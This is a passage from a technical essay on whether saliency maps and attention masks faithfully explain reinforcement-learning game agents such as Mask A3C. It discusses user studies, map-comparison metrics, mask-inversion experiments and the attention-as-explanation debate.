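Most of these examples are frames that researchers picked out after looking at the maps. Greydanus and colleagues recorded three episodes of 2,000 frames each and noted the strategies and features that stood out. This is a reasonable way to look for ideas, but if a striking match between a map and an agent's next move occurs by chance in one frame out of a hundred, 6,000 frames will contain about 60 such matches.

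The explanations can be flexible, too. Itaya and colleagues showed four of the Action Q-Transformer's 18 action maps for each of two Seaquest frames. In the first frame, the map for "up and right" was bright over a fish at the upper left, and the map for "down and right" was bright over a fish at the lower left. They concluded that each action's direction matched the fish's position. By their own description, the two match vertically but not horizontally.

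Their Breakout example is more convincing. The maps for "right" and "left" were bright on the corresponding sides of the paddle. When the ball came close, all four action maps were bright over the paddle, and brighter for actions with higher values.

An example from Pong shows that an explanation can sound reasonable and still be wrong. The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied often won with a "kill shot" that its opponent couldn't return. While the agent prepared this shot, its maps were bright over its own paddle and hardly anywhere else, not even over the ball. After the shot, they were bright only over the ball. Greydanus and colleagues argued that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent hardly needs to watch them, and that the agent had overfitted to this particular opponent.

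The agent has a memory, however, and the blur method changes only the current frame. If the memory already contains the ball's position and speed from earlier frames, blurring the ball for one frame may have little effect. The dark area over the ball could then mean that the agent had already been following it. Greydanus and colleagues tested the memory separately by shrinking its contents by 1%. This changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle, which fits with the agent using remembered information, though they warned that any disturbance might matter most at that moment.

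*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) includes a survey of how researchers have used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. The survey records whether each claim about an agent came with an experiment to test it. The claim that the Pong agent attends to little besides its own paddle had no such experiment.

### Whether the maps help people understand an agent

Even an accurate map is of little use if people misread it, so Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could help people spot a known flaw in agents. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, which encoded an expert agent's most likely move, and trained agents to copy the expert. These agents could succeed by reading the hints instead of learning the game. Control agents received random hints, so they had to use the rest of the screen. All the agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers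 couldn't tell the hint-trained agents from the controls by watching them play. The saliency maps revealed the difference in all three games.

Next, 31 students watched Breakout videos of one agent of each kind, first without maps and then with them. They had to say which agent had the more robust strategy. Converted from percentages to people, these were their answers:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
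|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Agent that used the hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

The maps helped, but 13 of the 31 students still didn't choose the correct agent. With the maps, 21 students recognised that the flawed agent mainly used the hint pixels. This flaw was unusually easy to see because the hints had their own place at the top of the screen. A map would be less helpful if an agent used the right object in the wrong way, for instance by swimming towards a shark. Every student had also already watched the same videos without the maps, which may have helped a little.

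*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger experiment with 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and predicted which object it would attack in each of 14 situations. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did. Some also saw saliency maps, some "reward bars", some both and some neither. For each action, the reward bars showed how many points of each kind the agent expected, such as points for damaging an enemy fort.

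The agent learned action values and had no actor. Its saliency maps showed which properties of the objects affected the expected rewards, so they were closer to value maps than to policy maps.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues also found a significant difference between everyone who had seen reward bars and everyone who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086). Participants' success at predicting the agent's moves varied greatly by situation, and there was no evidence that any group improved over time.

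The two kinds of explanation also seemed to help people notice different things. Fifteen participants mentioned that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. About half the participants saw the maps, so chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the maps about 15% of the time. The evidence for the reward bars is stronger. The agent expected large penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight people who noticed this error had seen the bars. That would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time.

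A value map can show that a critic's estimate depends on the friendly units, but not that the estimate is far too low. To catch errors like this one, someone checking a critic should also compare the state value with the reward that the agent goes on to collect.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also found saliency maps less helpful than information about rewards. It builds on HIGHLIGHTS, a method that summarises an agent's overall behaviour. Huber and colleagues had earlier found that adding saliency maps to these summaries did little for people's understanding. In the 2022 study, adding a breakdown of the agent's expected rewards helped substantially. The researchers suggest that the breakdown is more useful because it shows explicitly what the agent expects to gain.

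Some results are more favourable to heat maps. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants saw maps that highlighted whole objects in Pac-Man and could match them to the right game scenes. This shows that the maps are legible, but people could match a map to its scene even if the map were wrong about what the agent uses. Participants also predicted Pac-Man's next move and explained their prediction. In one scene, 60% of those who saw the maps predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down towards the pellets. *Why The Agent Made That Decision* reports that a method called VisionMask significantly improves human understanding.

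People can also learn to predict an agent without a heat map. *ATA* (2025) describes a method that sorts game states into clusters, so that knowing a state's cluster helps people predict the agent's action. In a user study, it improved the accuracy of people's predictions by 35.7% on average. A builder whose main goal is to make an agent predictable should compare heat maps with methods like this one, as well as with no explanation.

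None of these experiments tested whether separate maps for the actor and the critic help people. The 2024 user survey by Itaya and colleagues came closest, since it used Mask A3C's masks. To test this, a study would need to show one group only the policy mask and another group both masks. The value mask could make people worse at predicting the agent's actions. Someone who sees a full oxygen gauge highlighted might expect the submarine to surface, when the gauge is highlighted only because the full tank affects the critic's value estimate.

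## Measuring disagreement and ruling out false readings

Researchers made most of these comparisons by eye, on frames they had chosen. Calculating how much two maps differ in every frame of a recorded game leaves less room for choosing convenient examples. But we can't tell from this number why the maps differ, and two masks can differ even when the actor and the critic use the same parts of the screen.

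### Three numbers for one pair of maps

Suppose a Seaquest agent has masks of only 3 by 3 cells. In the current frame the submarine is in the centre, a shark is to its right, and the oxygen gauge covers the middle and right of the bottom row. The policy mask and the value mask are

$$M_p = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0.12 & 0.08 \\ 0.30 & 0.60 & 0.90 \\ 0.02 & 0.40 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_v = \begin{pmatrix} 0.20 & 0.30 & 0.25 \\ 0.45 & 0.50 & 0.70 \\ 0.60 & 0.90 & 0.80 \end{pmatrix}.$$

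*Rank correlation* measures whether the two maps put the cells in the same order. Rank the nine cells of each map from brightest to darkest, and let $d$ be the difference between a cell's two ranks. Spearman's coefficient is then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 94}{9 \times 80} \approx 0.22.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The bottom right cell lowers it most here because it ranks eighth in the policy mask and second in the value mask.

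*Top-k overlap*, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) calls feature agreement, is the share of the $k$ brightest cells that the maps have in common. With $k = 3$, the top cells of both maps include the shark and the middle of the gauge, so the overlap is 0.67. Two random maps would overlap by $k/n = 0.33$ on average and share at least two of their top three cells 23% of the time.

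*Sparsity*, computed separately for each map, is the share of cells below a threshold after dividing the map by its largest value. With a threshold of 0.1, the sparsity is 4/9, or 0.44, for the policy mask and 0 for the value mask.

These maps mostly agree on the brightest cells, but their overall rank correlation is low. In a real game, much of the grid may be empty background whose order is mostly noise, and rank correlation gives those cells as much weight as the ones showing the shark. Changing the threshold to 0.35 also changes the two sparsities, to 0.67 and 0.33. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) found that eight common measures rank the same saliency models inconsistently, so anyone who reports such a number should also report the measure and its settings.

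A low correlation can occur even when the actor and the critic use the same information, if their maps come from different explanation methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) applied rank correlation to different methods' explanations of the same prediction. The median correlation was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Comparing a policy mask with a value blur map would therefore mix disagreement between methods with disagreement between the actor and the critic, so both maps should come from the same method.

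### Sparsity of policy and value maps in Starpilot

Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) measured the sparsity of both maps in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, a study of whether agents play better with sharper images. They modified Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with random levels, to draw its screens at between 48 and 112 pixels per side instead of the usual 64. The screen shows the same part of the game at every resolution.

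The PPO agents used one of two image encoders. Impala flattens its last feature map into a single list, while Impoola averages each channel over all locations. With each encoder at its best settings, Impoola agents scored 28% higher than Impala agents on a set of levels almost none of which appeared in training (0.674 against 0.527, where 1 is optimal play and 0 is random play).

To investigate the difference, Trumpp and colleagues made gradient maps for Starpilot, a shooting game with small, fast projectiles. For every frame, they took the absolute values of the gradients of $\log \pi(a \mid x)$ and $V(x)$ with respect to the pixels $x$. They scaled each map from 0 to 1, clipping at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels wouldn't set the scale. They counted pixels above 0.1 as attended and defined sparsity as the share below that threshold, averaged over all frames in five episodes.

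Impoola's policy sparsity rose from about 0.72 at 64 pixels to 0.82 at 112 pixels, so the attended share of the screen fell from 28% to 18%. The area still attended to was mostly the agent's own ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. Impala's policy sparsity stayed roughly constant on test levels. Value sparsity was nearly flat for both encoders, and the value maps covered large parts of the scene.

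Trumpp and colleagues argue that this is expected because the state value is a global assessment, which fits the earlier argument that the critic must account for everything still to come. The actor and critic in these agents share all their layers up to a list of 256 numbers, and each then applies a single linear layer to that list. The contrast between the maps therefore comes entirely from how the two linear layers weight those numbers.

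The Impala and Impoola encoders received the same resolutions and normalisation, so extra pixels alone can't explain why only Impoola's policy maps became sparser. The maps are also far from pure noise. If every pixel's gradient were drawn independently from a normal distribution, this procedure would give a sparsity of about 0.20.

Normalising each map separately limits the conclusions, though. Suppose the $M_v$ above is a gradient map, which has no upper limit, and its largest value rises from 0.90 to 9.0. All the other cells then fall below a tenth of the maximum, and sparsity jumps from 0 to 0.89 although nothing else has changed. Clipping at the 99th percentile prevents one pixel from doing this, but not a group of pixels covering a few per cent of the screen. Sharper projectiles could raise the policy's sparsity by producing steeper gradients at their edges, even if the background affects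 the policy as much as before.

Normalisation also removes the absolute size of the gradients, so a frame in which the agent is almost certain of its action gets the same scale as one in which two actions are equally likely. The study therefore can't establish that the critic depends on the screen more than the actor does. Sparsity doesn't show whether the two maps mark the same places either, since two maps with a sparsity of 0.8 could overlap completely or not at all.

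Trumpp and colleagues chose Starpilot partly because higher resolution substantially improves play in that game. They found that, in Starpilot, the Impoola policy's gradient concentrates on a smaller part of the screen as resolution rises, while the value gradient does not. In a game with large, static obstacles, the policy maps might not change at all.

### Why brightness can mislead

All three measures above ignore a map's overall brightness, which is an advantage for masks. A value mask that is twice as bright on average as the policy mask doesn't show that the critic uses more of the screen, because a branch can compensate for halving its mask with larger output weights, as with the brightness penalty, or with larger features. Mask A3C can easily double its features, because doubling a ReLU layer's weights and biases doubles its output. Its sigmoid can accurately halve only dim cells.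 Lowering the sigmoid's input by 0.69 takes a cell from 0.04 to 0.020, but a cell at 0.90 only drops to 0.82. Still, neither loss fixes a mask's brightness, so two agents could play almost identically with masks of quite different brightness.

A bright cell in an attention map can also contain weak features. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this in BERT, a language model whose attention layers add up one vector per word, each multiplied by an attention weight. Earlier studies had found large weights on the marker that separates two passages of text, but the vectors multiplied by these large weights tended to be short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The separator's large weights and short vectors largely cancelled out, so it contributed little.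 The problem was concentrated in a few kinds of token, which were also the ones that stood out most in the attention maps. Vector length isn't enough to measure a token's influence either, because the next layer may give a long vector almost no weight.

The position of a cell can mislead as well. For a stack of convolutional layers, Trumpp and colleagues give the standard formula for the width of the image patch that one cell can depend on:

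$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l.$$

Here $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$, $s_l$ is how far the filter moves at each step, and $r_0 = j_0 = 1$. In Impala the result is 141 pixels, more than twice the width of a standard 64-pixel Procgen screen, so every cell of the final 8 by 8 grid can in principle depend on every pixel, although nearby pixels may matter much more.

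Mask A3C has fewer convolutional layers, but its ConvLSTM also spreads information between cells over time. If its filters are three cells wide and the cells are 8 pixels apart, information can cross an 80-pixel screen in about ten steps, which is less than a second of play at four frames per step.

### Comparing the mask with exact contributions

Weak features and small output weights are problems that a builder of Mask A3C can solve by calculation. The remedy follows from the architecture that Itaya and colleagues published, although they displayed only the masks. As the four-cell example illustrated, each action's score is a constant $b_a$ plus one contribution per cell, $C_{ij}(a) = M_{ij}\,u_{ij}(a)$. The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities, so the contributions also account exactly for how much more probable one action is than another:

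$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{up})}{\pi(\text{down})} = b_{\text{up}} - b_{\text{down}} + \sum_{ij}\bigl[C_{ij}(\text{up}) - C_{ij}(\text{down})\bigr].$$

To continue the 3 by 3 example, let $U$ contain what each cell would add to this sum if its mask were 1, and assume the two constants are equal. Multiplying each cell of $U$ by the policy mask gives the actual contributions $D$:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0.5 & -1.0 \\ 0.1 & -0.5 & 0.2 \\ 2.0 & 4.0 & 20.0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0.06 & -0.08 \\ 0.03 & -0.30 & 0.18 \\ 0.04 & 1.60 & 0.80 \end{pmatrix}.$$

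The contributions sum to 2.38, so "up" is $e^{2.38} \approx 10.8$ times as probable as "down". The shark's cell is the brightest in the mask but only fourth by size of contribution. The bottom right cell, part of the gauge, is second by size of contribution, although its mask value is only 0.04. Removing the shark's contribution would lower the ratio to 9.0, and removing the bottom right cell's would lower it to 4.9. The rank correlation between the mask values and the absolute contributions is 0.35.

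In this example the submarine is going up mainly because of its oxygen, but someone looking only at the mask would probably conclude that the shark is the reason.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves the equivalent result for image classifiers that end in one fully connected layer. HiResCAM multiplies each feature by the gradient of the score with respect to that feature. In such a network this gradient is the output weight, so the products are the terms the network adds up. For Mask A3C, a builder should take the gradient at the masked features, because the products no longer add up to the score if the gradient also flows back through the layer that computes the mask.

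Grad-CAM, a more popular method, averages each channel's gradient over all locations before multiplying it by the channel's activations. Draelos and Carin showed that it can highlight locations that didn't raise the score. The averaging would be particularly harmful in a game where position matters. In Breakout, a feature that detects the ball should raise the score of "left" when the ball is on the left and lower it when the ball is on the right. If the gradients are 2 on one side and −2 on the other, their average is zero and Grad-CAM misses the ball.

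The contributions are exact only for the last layer. They show which cells the score came from, but each cell still contains information from a wide area and from earlier frames. They also depend on a reference point, which in the sum above is features of zero, a state that may never occur in play. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. A patch of water that adds 2 to the state value in every frame looks important, but the network would behave the same if that 2 were part of the constant. Subtracting each cell's average contribution over many frames removes such constants and leaves what is unusual about the current frame.

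Contributions could also help resolve the conflict over the oxygen gauge. Plotting how much the gauge's cells add to the state value as oxygen falls would show whether they add most when the tank is full, which the value mask's brightness can't show.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers have argued about a similar problem since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers that give each word an attention weight, with the weights summing to one. They reasoned that if the weights explained a prediction *faithfully*, meaning that they marked what determined it, then they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

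They found neither consistently. Most of their classifiers used a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients (Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 also means identical orders) averaged 0.37. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. In one film review, shuffling the weights at random typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. They also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction, for instance by moving the emphasis from "waste" to "was".

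An encoder that processed each word separately did much better, with correlations of about 0.65 on both sets of texts. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM was the problem because its output for one word can contain information about all the others. Their classifier's formula supports this. Before the final squashing function, its score is a weighted average

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t),$$

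where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$, $h_t$ is the BiLSTM's output there and $\theta$ contains the output weights. If mixing makes $\theta \cdot h_t$ equal to 3 for every word, the score is 3 whatever the attention weights are. The exact contribution of a word is $\alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$, the counterpart of $C_{ij}$, and a heat map of $\alpha_t$ shows only half of it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, though the attention differed less than in the earlier experiments.

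Wiegreffe and Pinter then used attention weights to guide a simple model that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a copying model. The original weights therefore captured something about which words matter. They concluded that attention can provide *an* explanation, though not the only one, and that their results should concern anyone who wants a single faithful account.

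Later work has not settled whether attention explains a model's predictions. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defend attention by isolating the effective part of the weights, which they find has a causal role in predictions. Raw weights could still be misleading under this account. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran experiments with people on tasks where attention correlated with importance, and still found the maps unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five versions of a message to a language model. The version that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only effective version ranked third in attention. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still treats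 attention scores as a useful partial explanation, citing Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument.

These results don't transfer directly to Mask A3C. Its mask values don't have to sum to one, and its output layer has separate weights for each location, so different masks are less likely to give the same output. But its ConvLSTM mixes locations much as a BiLSTM mixes words, so its masks may agree only weakly with gradient maps.

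Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's controls are useful for masks. One is to train the model with equal attention weights, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On one set of news articles, equal weights lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped that task. Itaya and colleagues' baseline without masks is the same kind of control, since leaving out a mask is the same as fixing it at 1. The baseline scored slightly higher than the two-mask agent in Breakout and Beamrider, which makes those games weak test cases for the masks. A trained agent may still rely on a mask it could have learned to do without, so this control can't replace inverting the mask after training.

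The other control is to train the same model from several random starting points and measure how much the attention varies. For Mask A3C, this would show whether the policy and value masks differ by more than chance. A builder could feed one recorded game to several trained agents and compute the rank correlation between their policy masks, frame by frame. A correlation of 0.22 between one agent's policy and value masks would show a real difference if different agents' policy masks correlate at 0.9, but would be little evidence of one if they correlate at only 0.3. Itaya and colleagues trained five agents for each method, so they could have made this comparison without more training.

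## Testing a mask by inverting or replacing it

Itaya and colleagues inverted the policy masks during play to test whether trained agents depend on them. They reasoned that the score would stay the same if the mask contributed nothing to the agent's actions and fall sharply if it contributed a lot.

### Scores with the policy mask inverted

At every step, the inversion test replaces the policy mask $M$ with

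$$M_{\text{inverse}} = 1 - M.$$

Inverting a mask replaces each value $m$ with $1 - m$, so a cell at 0.90 drops to 0.10 and a cell at 0.04 rises to 0.96. The rest of the network is unchanged. Since $1 - \sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$, flipping the sign of the mask layer's weights and bias has the same effect. The test therefore takes a line or two of code.

Itaya and colleagues ran 100 episodes in each of six games and compared the results with those of an agent that acted at random. The table shows the average scores for the agent with two masks. The last column is a recalculation.

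| Game | Normal mask | Inverted mask | Random play | Reported fall | Fall measured against random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 | 96.3% | 101.1% |
| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Beamrider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 | 99.1% | 85.6% |
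| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 | 95.8% | 97.0% |

They concluded that the bright area of the policy mask can represent a useful area for choosing high-scoring actions.

In five of the games, the reported fall is the drop divided by the normal score. This treats a score of zero as the worst possible result, although random play usually earns some points. The last column instead uses

$$\frac{\text{normal} - \text{inverted}}{\text{normal} - \text{random}},$$

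which is 100% when the inverted agent does exactly as badly as random play.

The correction is small except in Fishing Derby, where scores can be negative. The score there fell by 109 points, which is 318% of the normal score of 34.3. The reported 99.09% matches a different formula, drop ÷ (drop + 1), or 109/110. The same formula reproduces the paper's other three Fishing Derby percentages. It gives almost 100% for any large drop, and 90% for a drop of only 9 points. The inverted agent lost about 86% of its advantage over random play, the smallest loss in the six games.

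Policy Mask A3C, which has no value mask, gave similar results. Measured against random play, its scores fell by between 86.7% in Fishing Derby and 99.8% in Breakout. Falls this large are not noise, even though Itaya and colleagues tested one selected agent per game and design and did not report the spread between training runs.

The remaining differences from random play are harder to interpret. With its mask inverted, the two-mask agent scored almost six times as much as random play in Beamrider and three times as much in Space Invaders. Part of its policy may have survived, but an agent that only fired might also beat random play in a shooting game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the inverted agent did worse than random play, possibly because it kept pushing against a wall. The best score from repeating a single action would be a useful extra baseline.

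### Why a collapse doesn't validate the bright regions

The test shows that these agents depend on their policy masks. It doesn't show whether they depend on the regions the masks highlight, because inversion dims the bright cells and also brightens the dim ones, and either change could ruin the agent's play.

The 3 by 3 Seaquest example from the previous section shows how this can happen. In that example the shark had the brightest cell, at 0.90, while one cell of the oxygen gauge had a mask value of only 0.04 but a very large output weight. The two halves of the inversion can be applied separately:

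| Policy mask | How many times as probable "up" is as "down" |
|---|---|
| Normal, $M$ | 10.8 |
| Only the bright cells dimmed, $\min(M, 1-M)$ | 10.2 |
| Only the dim cells brightened, $\max(M, 1-M)$ | about 26 billion |
| Fully inverted, $1-M$ | about 24 billion |

Dimming the shark's cell makes almost no difference. Nearly all of the effect comes from the gauge cell, whose contribution grows 24-fold when its mask value rises from 0.04 to 0.96. If the same thing happened in later frames, the submarine would rise to the surface and stay there, and its score would collapse. Someone who saw the collapse and the original heat map would probably conclude that the agent had been relying on the shark.

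The output layer learned its weights while the mask kept that gauge cell at a few per cent of full strength, so it was never trained on such features. An agent can therefore fail because its features differ from those in training, even if they still contain all the information it needs.

### Separating unfamiliar features from missing information

One way to tell these two causes apart is to make the same replacement during training, so that the network can adapt to it. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) gave every word the same attention weight in text models, either only after training or both during and after it.

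| Task | Normal score | Change if equal weights come only after training | Change if training also uses equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 90.7 | −6.3 | −0.8 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 75.7 | −42.9 | −41.8 |
| Translating image captions | 31.3 | −29.4 | −10.4 |

For film reviews, most of the drop in performance disappeared when the model was trained with equal weights, so the task hardly needed attention. For sentence pairs, training with equal weights made little difference, so the model needed to weight words differently. Translation was in between. An experimenter who only changed the weights after training would have overestimated the importance of attention in two of the three tasks.

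Mask A3C's score table allows a rough version of this comparison, with the agent trained without masks standing in for the equal-weights model. In every game except Seaquest, the maskless agent scored no more than 14% below the two-mask agent. This pattern is closest to that of the film reviews. Most of these games can be learned without a mask, but an agent that learned with a mask can't play with it inverted.

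Vashishth and colleagues also argue that attention over a single text is a *gate*, a multiplier that the network computes from the same features it multiplies. They conclude that such weights don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. Mask A3C's masks fit this description even better, since they use a sigmoid, the usual function for a gate. But the conclusion is too strong, because a gate that opens only when a shark is near would reveal something about the agent's reasoning. Whether a particular mask does so has to be tested.

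Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed the inverted control from the 2021 Mask A3C paper, but trained new agents with the inverted map. They first trained a network to find the parts of the screen that best predict what human players do next. They then froze its maps and used them to mask the input features of Q-learning agents in six Atari games, with three training runs per game. On a scale where random play is 0 and an agent without a mask is 1, the masked agents averaged 1.10 and agents with the inverted map averaged 0.68.

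Agents that trained with an inverted map therefore kept about two-thirds of the normal advantage over random play. In the 2021 test, no agent kept more than about 14%. The experiments used different masks and algorithms, so we can't attribute the whole gap to training, but it suggests that unfamiliar features caused much of the 2021 collapse. Seaquest is again an exception, because agents with the inverted map learned almost nothing there.

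The 0.68 result also has problems. The normal maps had an average brightness of 16%, so the inverted ones had 84% and let through far more of the screen. An inverted map also leaves a hole where the important object is, and an agent can learn to use its position. Krauss and Yairi note that their normal maps can also carry information from the areas they hide, because the network reads the whole screen before it draws the map.

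Training Mask A3C from scratch with an inverted mask wouldn't test the mask, because the mask layer could learn weights with the opposite sign and produce an ordinary Mask A3C agent. A better test is to freeze a trained agent and retrain only the policy branch's output layer with the inverted mask. If the score recovers, the collapse came mostly from unfamiliar features. If it doesn't, the bright cells probably let through information that the agent couldn't get elsewhere.

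### Replacing the mask with something milder

Other replacements require no retraining and change the features less drastically or more specifically. Each keeps some property of the mask and removes another.

| Replacement for the policy mask | What it keeps | If the score holds up | If the score collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | All features, at full strength | The trained agent doesn't need the mask to suppress anything | The agent needs some cells suppressed, or the features are now too strong |
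| One constant value, equal to the mask's mean | Average brightness | The pattern of bright and dark cells hardly matters | The pattern matters, or some normally dim cells are now too strong |
| The same values, shuffled among the cells | Average brightness and contrast | It hardly matters which cells are bright | The arrangement matters, or the agent can't cope with scattered patterns |
| The mask from another frame | A pattern that occurs in real play | The mask works mostly as a fixed filter | The mask has to follow what is on the screen now |
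| Graded inversion | The order of the cells, up to the halfway point | The agent tolerates changes in contrast | It depends on how early the score falls |
| The value mask, scaled to the same mean | A real pattern for the same frame | The differences between the two masks hardly affect play | The agent needs the policy mask's own pattern |

The all-ones mask should be tested alongside the constant mask, because the all-ones mask changes the overall strength of the features as well as their pattern. *An Initial Attempt of Combining Visual Selective Attention with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and Ballard, 2018) found that strength can matter a great deal. The agent, which had to catch a falling ball against a distracting background, caught only about half the balls even with a handmade mask that marked the ball and the paddle exactly. It caught more than 90% when an extra layer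 also kept the features at a standard scale. The extra layer didn't help without the mask. The experiment tested masks during learning, not in a trained agent, but it shows that an agent can fail even when its mask marks all the right objects.

A constant mask can still disturb an agent badly. In the 3 by 3 example, setting every cell of the policy mask to the mask's mean of 0.28 would raise the gauge cell from 0.04 and make "up" about 1,500 times as probable as "down". Fixing each cell at its own average over many frames disturbs the agent less. Cells that are usually dim stay dim, and the mask loses only its response to the current frame.

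Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights in text models and found that this often barely changed a prediction. But when their model judged from medical notes whether a patient had diabetes, shuffling had a large effect on the positive cases. They suspected that a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis. In a game, a new shuffle for every frame would also make the features flicker, which never happens in normal play. Keeping the same shuffle for a whole episode avoids that.

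Graded inversion moves the mask towards its opposite in small steps:

$$M_\alpha = (1-\alpha)M + \alpha(1-M) = \alpha + (1-2\alpha)M.$$

The mask is normal at $\alpha = 0$, equal to 0.5 in every cell at $\alpha = 0.5$, and fully inverted at $\alpha = 1$. Below 0.5, the brightest cells are still the brightest, so a heat map stretched to its full colour range would look the same at $\alpha = 0.2$ as at 0. If the score has already collapsed at 0.2, the failure can't be due to the mask highlighting the wrong places. The agent must depend on the exact strength of its features, which the heat map doesn't show. If the score falls only around or after $\alpha = 0.5$, the order of the cells matters more.

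Swapping in the value mask is the only replacement in the table that tests whether having two different masks matters. If the two masks had a rank correlation of only 0.22 but the agent played just as well with either one in its policy branch, the difference between them would have little effect on how the agent chooses actions.

The strongest support for a heat map would be finding that dimming only the bright cells ruins the agent's play, while setting the dim cells to zero does not. Mott and colleagues set their agent's small attention weights to zero, but did not remove the large ones for comparison. Over 15 runs per game, the agent scored 88% of its original score in Breakout (±11), 89% in Ms. Pac-Man (±13), 98% in Space Invaders (±12) and 116% in Seaquest (±29). These results are consistent with a modest loss but not a collapse.

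*Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes close to comparing replacement masks. It describes several masks, each trained with a different setting to explain the same agent. The agent earned less reward with masks that left out relevant objects and with masks that let through too much background.

Full inversion is the only one of these replacements known to have been used in published work on Mask A3C or another agent with separate policy and value masks. Itaya and colleagues evaluated their later Action Q-Transformer only with scores and pictures of its attention. Mask A3C's code is public, so the missing tests would mostly take computing time.

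### Measuring the effect before the agent goes off course

A game score also includes the lasting effects of early mistakes. If an inverted mask makes a Breakout agent miss the ball once, the agent loses a life, however well it would have played afterwards. In other games, a few bad moves can put the agent in situations it never encountered in training.

A builder can avoid this by recording games played with the normal mask and computing, for each recorded frame, what the agent would have done with a different one. This is easy in Mask A3C because the masks come after the ConvLSTM, so changing a mask doesn't alter the agent's memory. The difference between the two sets of action probabilities can be measured with the total variation distance, which Vashishth and colleagues used for text models:

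$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac12 \sum_a \bigl|\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\bigr|.$$

The distance between the two policies is 0 when their action probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. If the distance is small on recorded frames but the score collapses, that would mean small errors build up during play. A distance that is already large at the first frame would mean the mask directly affects the choice of action.

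### Testing the value mask against actual returns

Itaya and colleagues inverted only the policy mask. Inverting the value mask of a trained agent could not have changed its score, because the critic doesn't choose actions. So an unchanged score would not be evidence that the value mask is unimportant to the critic.

The critic predicts the return, so the right test is how much worse its predictions become when the mask changes. For each recorded frame, a builder can compute the return $R_t$ the agent went on to collect and compare it with the critic's estimate $V_M(s_t)$ under each mask $M$. The builder can use all the replacements in the table, with the policy mask now swapped into the value branch. Testing every mask on the same games removes a lot of noise.

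Even a perfect critic would make errors, because the same situation can turn out well or badly. The mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R_t - V_M)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(V^\pi - V_M)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(R_t - V^\pi)^2\bigr].$$

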